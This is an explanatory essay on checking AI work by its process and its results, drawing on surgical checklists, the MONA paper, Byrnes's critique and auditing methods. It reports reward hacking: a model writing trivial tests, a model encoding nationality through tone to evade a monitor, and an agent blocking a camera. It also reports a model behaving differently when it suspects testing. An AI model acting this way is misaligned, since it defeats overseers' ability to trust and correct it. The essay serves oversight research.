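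Managers' decisions about which projects to fund may be an exception to this pattern. In *How to improve project funding decisions*, van Rinsum (2020) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which a focus on process led to better decisions than a focus on outcomes.

None of these findings transfers directly to AI. The case for process accountability is partly that people think less flexibly when they are anxious about results, and there is no reason to expect that of a model in training. The finding about rewarded habits seems more relevant because it doesn't depend on emotion.

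### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is a codified protocol of only 19 items. According to NEJM Clinician, the steps include having the patient confirm their identity and operation, marking the site, and taking a formal pause.

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients at eight hospitals around the world before the hospitals introduced a checklist with 3,955 patients afterwards. The complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the rate of deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% (about 56 deaths) to 0.8% (about 32). The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes, or from staff taking more care because researchers were collecting data.

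Thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist, and Ontario required it. Researchers later compared more than 100,000 operations in the three months before each of 101 Ontario hospitals adopted it with a similar number in the three months after. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, an odds ratio of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), and complications hardly changed. The interval rules out anything close to the halving of deaths in the first study, but it is consistent with a reduction of up to a fifth, which would be well worthwhile for such a cheap measure.

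Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued that the checklist had probably failed in Ontario because teams didn't really use it. The hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation, but a nurse can tick a box without anyone pausing to talk. Others thought three months was too short for teams to change how they worked, or that Ontario's hospitals were already too safe to improve much. The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit.

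We can't settle this with the Ontario data, which include deaths but no independent observations of what teams did in the operating theatre. If officials had looked only at reported checklist use, they would have called the policy a success. With only the death rates, they couldn't tell whether to improve the checklist or the way teams used it. Observing a random sample of operations would have helped them decide.

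### Rewarding steps without later results

An AI developer who judges both steps and results has to combine them carefully in training. Reinforcement learning normally trains each step on the total reward that follows it, so even if a supervisor scores every step, a model can learn to use an early step to make a later score easier to earn. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking in *MONA*, a paper named after their remedy, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

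With T steps in a task, the two methods train step t to maximise different things:

ordinary training: rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA: Iₜ + Aₜ

Here r is the reward for a step, I is the part the step earns immediately, and A is the overseer's approval, a judgement of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer looks ahead, so the model can still learn to make useful long-term plans. But the overseer has to judge the step before seeing its results, and nothing that happens later affects the step's reward.

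In the first experiment, a model wrote ten tests for a small program and then wrote the program. A grader checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program then earned points for passing the model's own tests. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9, and the program then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests or 1.0 on the trivial ones. If both scores count equally, ordinary training favours trivial tests, because they lead to a total of 1.9 rather than 1.5. MONA scores the tests only on the 0.9 they earn themselves, so it favours neither.

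With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same right answer. Its programs scored well on these and badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had the same scores to learn from. It earned less reward but wrote better programs.

The second experiment is closer to a protocol. A model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application using only the summary. Another model penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues invented the applications so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

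Both versions of the model passed the monitor almost perfectly. But the version with ordinary training made better decisions than are possible from the finances alone, because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. Changing applicants' nationalities sharply reduced this version's score but didn't affect the score of the version trained with MONA.

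The monitor probably didn't teach the model to hide nationality. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning it, and the model still used tone instead. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. Either way, a supervisor who read the summaries one at a time would have found nothing wrong. The bias showed up only when the researchers compared pairs of summaries that differed in a single word.

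The benefit also depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In another version, a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision from each summary, and the result of that decision became the approval score. Even with MONA training, the model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the fixed copy responded to tone. To get MONA's benefit, an overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks sensible, without trying it out first.

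These are small demonstrations. The two experiments with language models used Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, on tasks with only two steps, and the researchers designed the tasks to reward cheating. They explored longer tasks only in a simple grid game, where an agent trained to plan far ahead learned to block a camera so it could score twice. They also tried an auction between two agents, but ordinary training didn't produce stable cheating for MONA to prevent.

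MONA can't stop a model from cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. MONA also loses good strategies that the overseer wouldn't have thought of. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have discouraged it.

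Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces a model at least as good as an expert if the approval scores accurately estimate how well that expert would do from each point onwards. Few overseers can estimate this so accurately. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer understand well enough to judge. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think developers can still detect most cheating and correct the rewards.

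### Hidden thinking between the steps

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, analysed the same idea before it had this name, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*. He describes a version he learned from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. An AI system thinks without access to the internet or to people, then proposes one step, such as sending a particular email. Usually a simple program carries out the step, but occasionally a person stops the work first and grades the proposal. The grade trains only the thinking done since the previous step.

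Byrnes agrees that developers can prevent one dangerous pattern by never training a system on what its actions achieved. Suppose a system does something slightly harmful that nobody notices, such as manipulating a customer, and gets a better result. Ordinary training would reinforce the behaviour because it worked, and over time the system might become bolder and better at hiding it.

But the person grades only the proposal, which is itself the result of thinking that nobody sees, so Byrnes at first thought the name "process-based" was "almost a shell game". The system also learns to write proposals that look better than they are. Byrnes considers this much less dangerous than learning to manipulate the outside world, but this habit still makes the proposals less reliable.

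His larger worry is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behaviour in new situations. A person who grades a proposal thinks about its consequences, so a system must consider them too to get good grades. It might come to pursue some of those consequences for their own sake. Such a system could do well in every check and then do something irreversible in a situation unlike any in its training. Karnofsky thinks this is noticeably less likely than a system learning bad behaviour because the behaviour worked. Neither has experimental evidence on this point.

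Byrnes is more confident that this kind of supervision would make a system much less useful. If an AI designing an aircraft proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it treats its steel at, the person grading the proposal would need to know almost as much about the project as the AI does to tell whether this is the most useful next step or one of a thousand equally plausible questions. Requests for information are especially hard to judge. The AI may say it needs to buy a $225 safety standard because it is unsure of a rule, when it already knows the rule and has learned that such requests get good grades.

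He thinks such a system might achieve nothing important. However, he is writing about a future type of AI that learns mainly through reinforcement, and says his argument may not apply to language models. Farquhar and colleagues are more hopeful because judging a plan is usually easier than making one. As with Wentworth's objection to decomposition, the problem should be smaller for screening trials than for choosing a review's question.

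### Testing with known answers

A supervisor can't learn from MONA or a protocol whether steps that look sensible lead to correct answers. In the experiment on risk-of-bias ratings, rewarding the steps achieved little until the researchers also rewarded correct verdicts. When nobody knows the right verdict, a supervisor can still test results indirectly.

Supervisors can check results by mixing questions with known answers into ordinary work. For example, a review team could take trials that experts have already judged eligible, add them to the records an AI system screens, and count how many of those trials the system rejects.

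A perfect score on a short test is weaker evidence than it seems. If a system's true error rate is e, its chance of making no mistakes on n independent questions is (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%, so

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Questions answered without a mistake | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
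| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Unless the test is very short, dividing 3 by the number of questions gives nearly the same answer. One mistake in 20 questions would raise the limit from 14% to about 22%.

A developer can also unintentionally make a poor system look good by reusing the same test. A system with a 10% error rate has about a 12% chance of getting all 20 questions on a test right. If the developer tries ten equally poor versions, and their results are independent, there is a 73% chance that at least one will get a perfect score. Reporting that version's score would be misleading, so a supervisor needs fresh questions for the final test.

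Test questions also have to resemble the real work. Experts agree more easily on clear cases, so questions with known answers tend to be easier than the rest. A model may also have seen the answers in training, especially if they come from published reviews. And it may recognise that it is being tested, as Claude Mythos 5.2 often suspected in AISI's evaluations, and answer more carefully than usual. Taking questions from recent, unpublished work and presenting them in the same format as the real work would reduce these problems, though the experts' answers might still be wrong.

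### Repetition and forecasts

When the correct answers aren't known, a supervisor can have someone else do the same work independently and then look into any disagreements. A person or a different model is better for this than a second run of the same model, because two runs share many of their mistakes, as GPT-5.4's did in the review of research on gaze. The check works especially well if the second worker starts from the original papers and can't see the first system's notes. If developers reward systems for agreeing, the systems may learn to give whichever answer another system is most likely to give.

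Supervisors can check a forecast against what actually happens rather than against another opinion. Before the results of a large trial are known, an AI system that has reviewed the earlier trials could estimate the probability that the treatment will reduce deaths by at least 10%. Researchers have compared meta-analyses with later trials in hindsight, but recording forecasts in advance leaves less room to choose which comparisons to report.

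The forecasts have to be precise enough to score. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean any probability from 0.1 to 0.9. Forecasters who are wrong can also say that the event nearly happened, or that it still will. Giving a numerical probability and a deadline removes most of these excuses.

The Brier score also discourages exaggeration. Suppose a system estimates that a trial has a 70% chance of success. If it reports 70%, its expected score is 0.42. If it reports 100%, its expected score is 0.60, which is worse.

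One result shows very little, because a good forecaster who says 70% should be wrong three times in ten. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how critics blame intelligence agencies for missed threats and false alarms, even when nobody could have predicted the event. Tetlock and Mellers want politicians of both parties to agree in advance on how to measure accuracy, so that neither side can dismiss the results as political.

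A system could improve its score by choosing easy questions or by influencing the events it forecasts. The supervisor should choose the questions and prefer events that the system can't affect. The harder problem is that only near-term forecasts can be scored soon enough to be useful. A good record of predicting trial results due next year is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the system can predict a vaccine's effects over thirty years. Questions of this sort led Stuhlmüller and Byun to favour judging the process.

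### Auditing a random sample

A supervisor can also pick some finished work at random and have experts redo it or check it closely. Unlike a set of prepared questions, a random sample represents the real work, including its difficult cases.

Random samples are poor at finding rare mistakes, though. In the earlier example of 10,000 records, the software kept 790 and rejected 9,210. Suppose experts read a random 300 of the rejected records and find no relevant studies. At 95% confidence, the error rate among rejected records could still be about 1%, so the software might have missed about 90 relevant studies, nearly as many as the 97 it found. To rule out even five missed studies with the same confidence, the experts would have to read about 4,150 of the rejected records, or 45%.

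The team could find more mistakes with the same effort by mainly checking records that the software nearly kept or that a second model judged differently. It would still need some random checks to find mistakes that both models made with confidence. Adding 100 studies already known to be eligible would reduce the work needed to measure the share of eligible studies that the software misses, provided that the added studies are no easier to recognise than the others.

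The quality of an audit also depends on the auditors. If they read the system's explanation first, a persuasive argument may lead them to accept a wrong answer, so they should reach their own judgement before reading it.

Training the system on every mistake the audits find is risky. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the faults that remain are the ones the monitor can't detect. A supervisor can instead use some audits for training and keep others, ideally by different auditors with different methods, only for measuring how well the system works. If the two sets of audits begin to give different results, the system may have learned to satisfy the auditors whose findings were used in training without doing the work any better.
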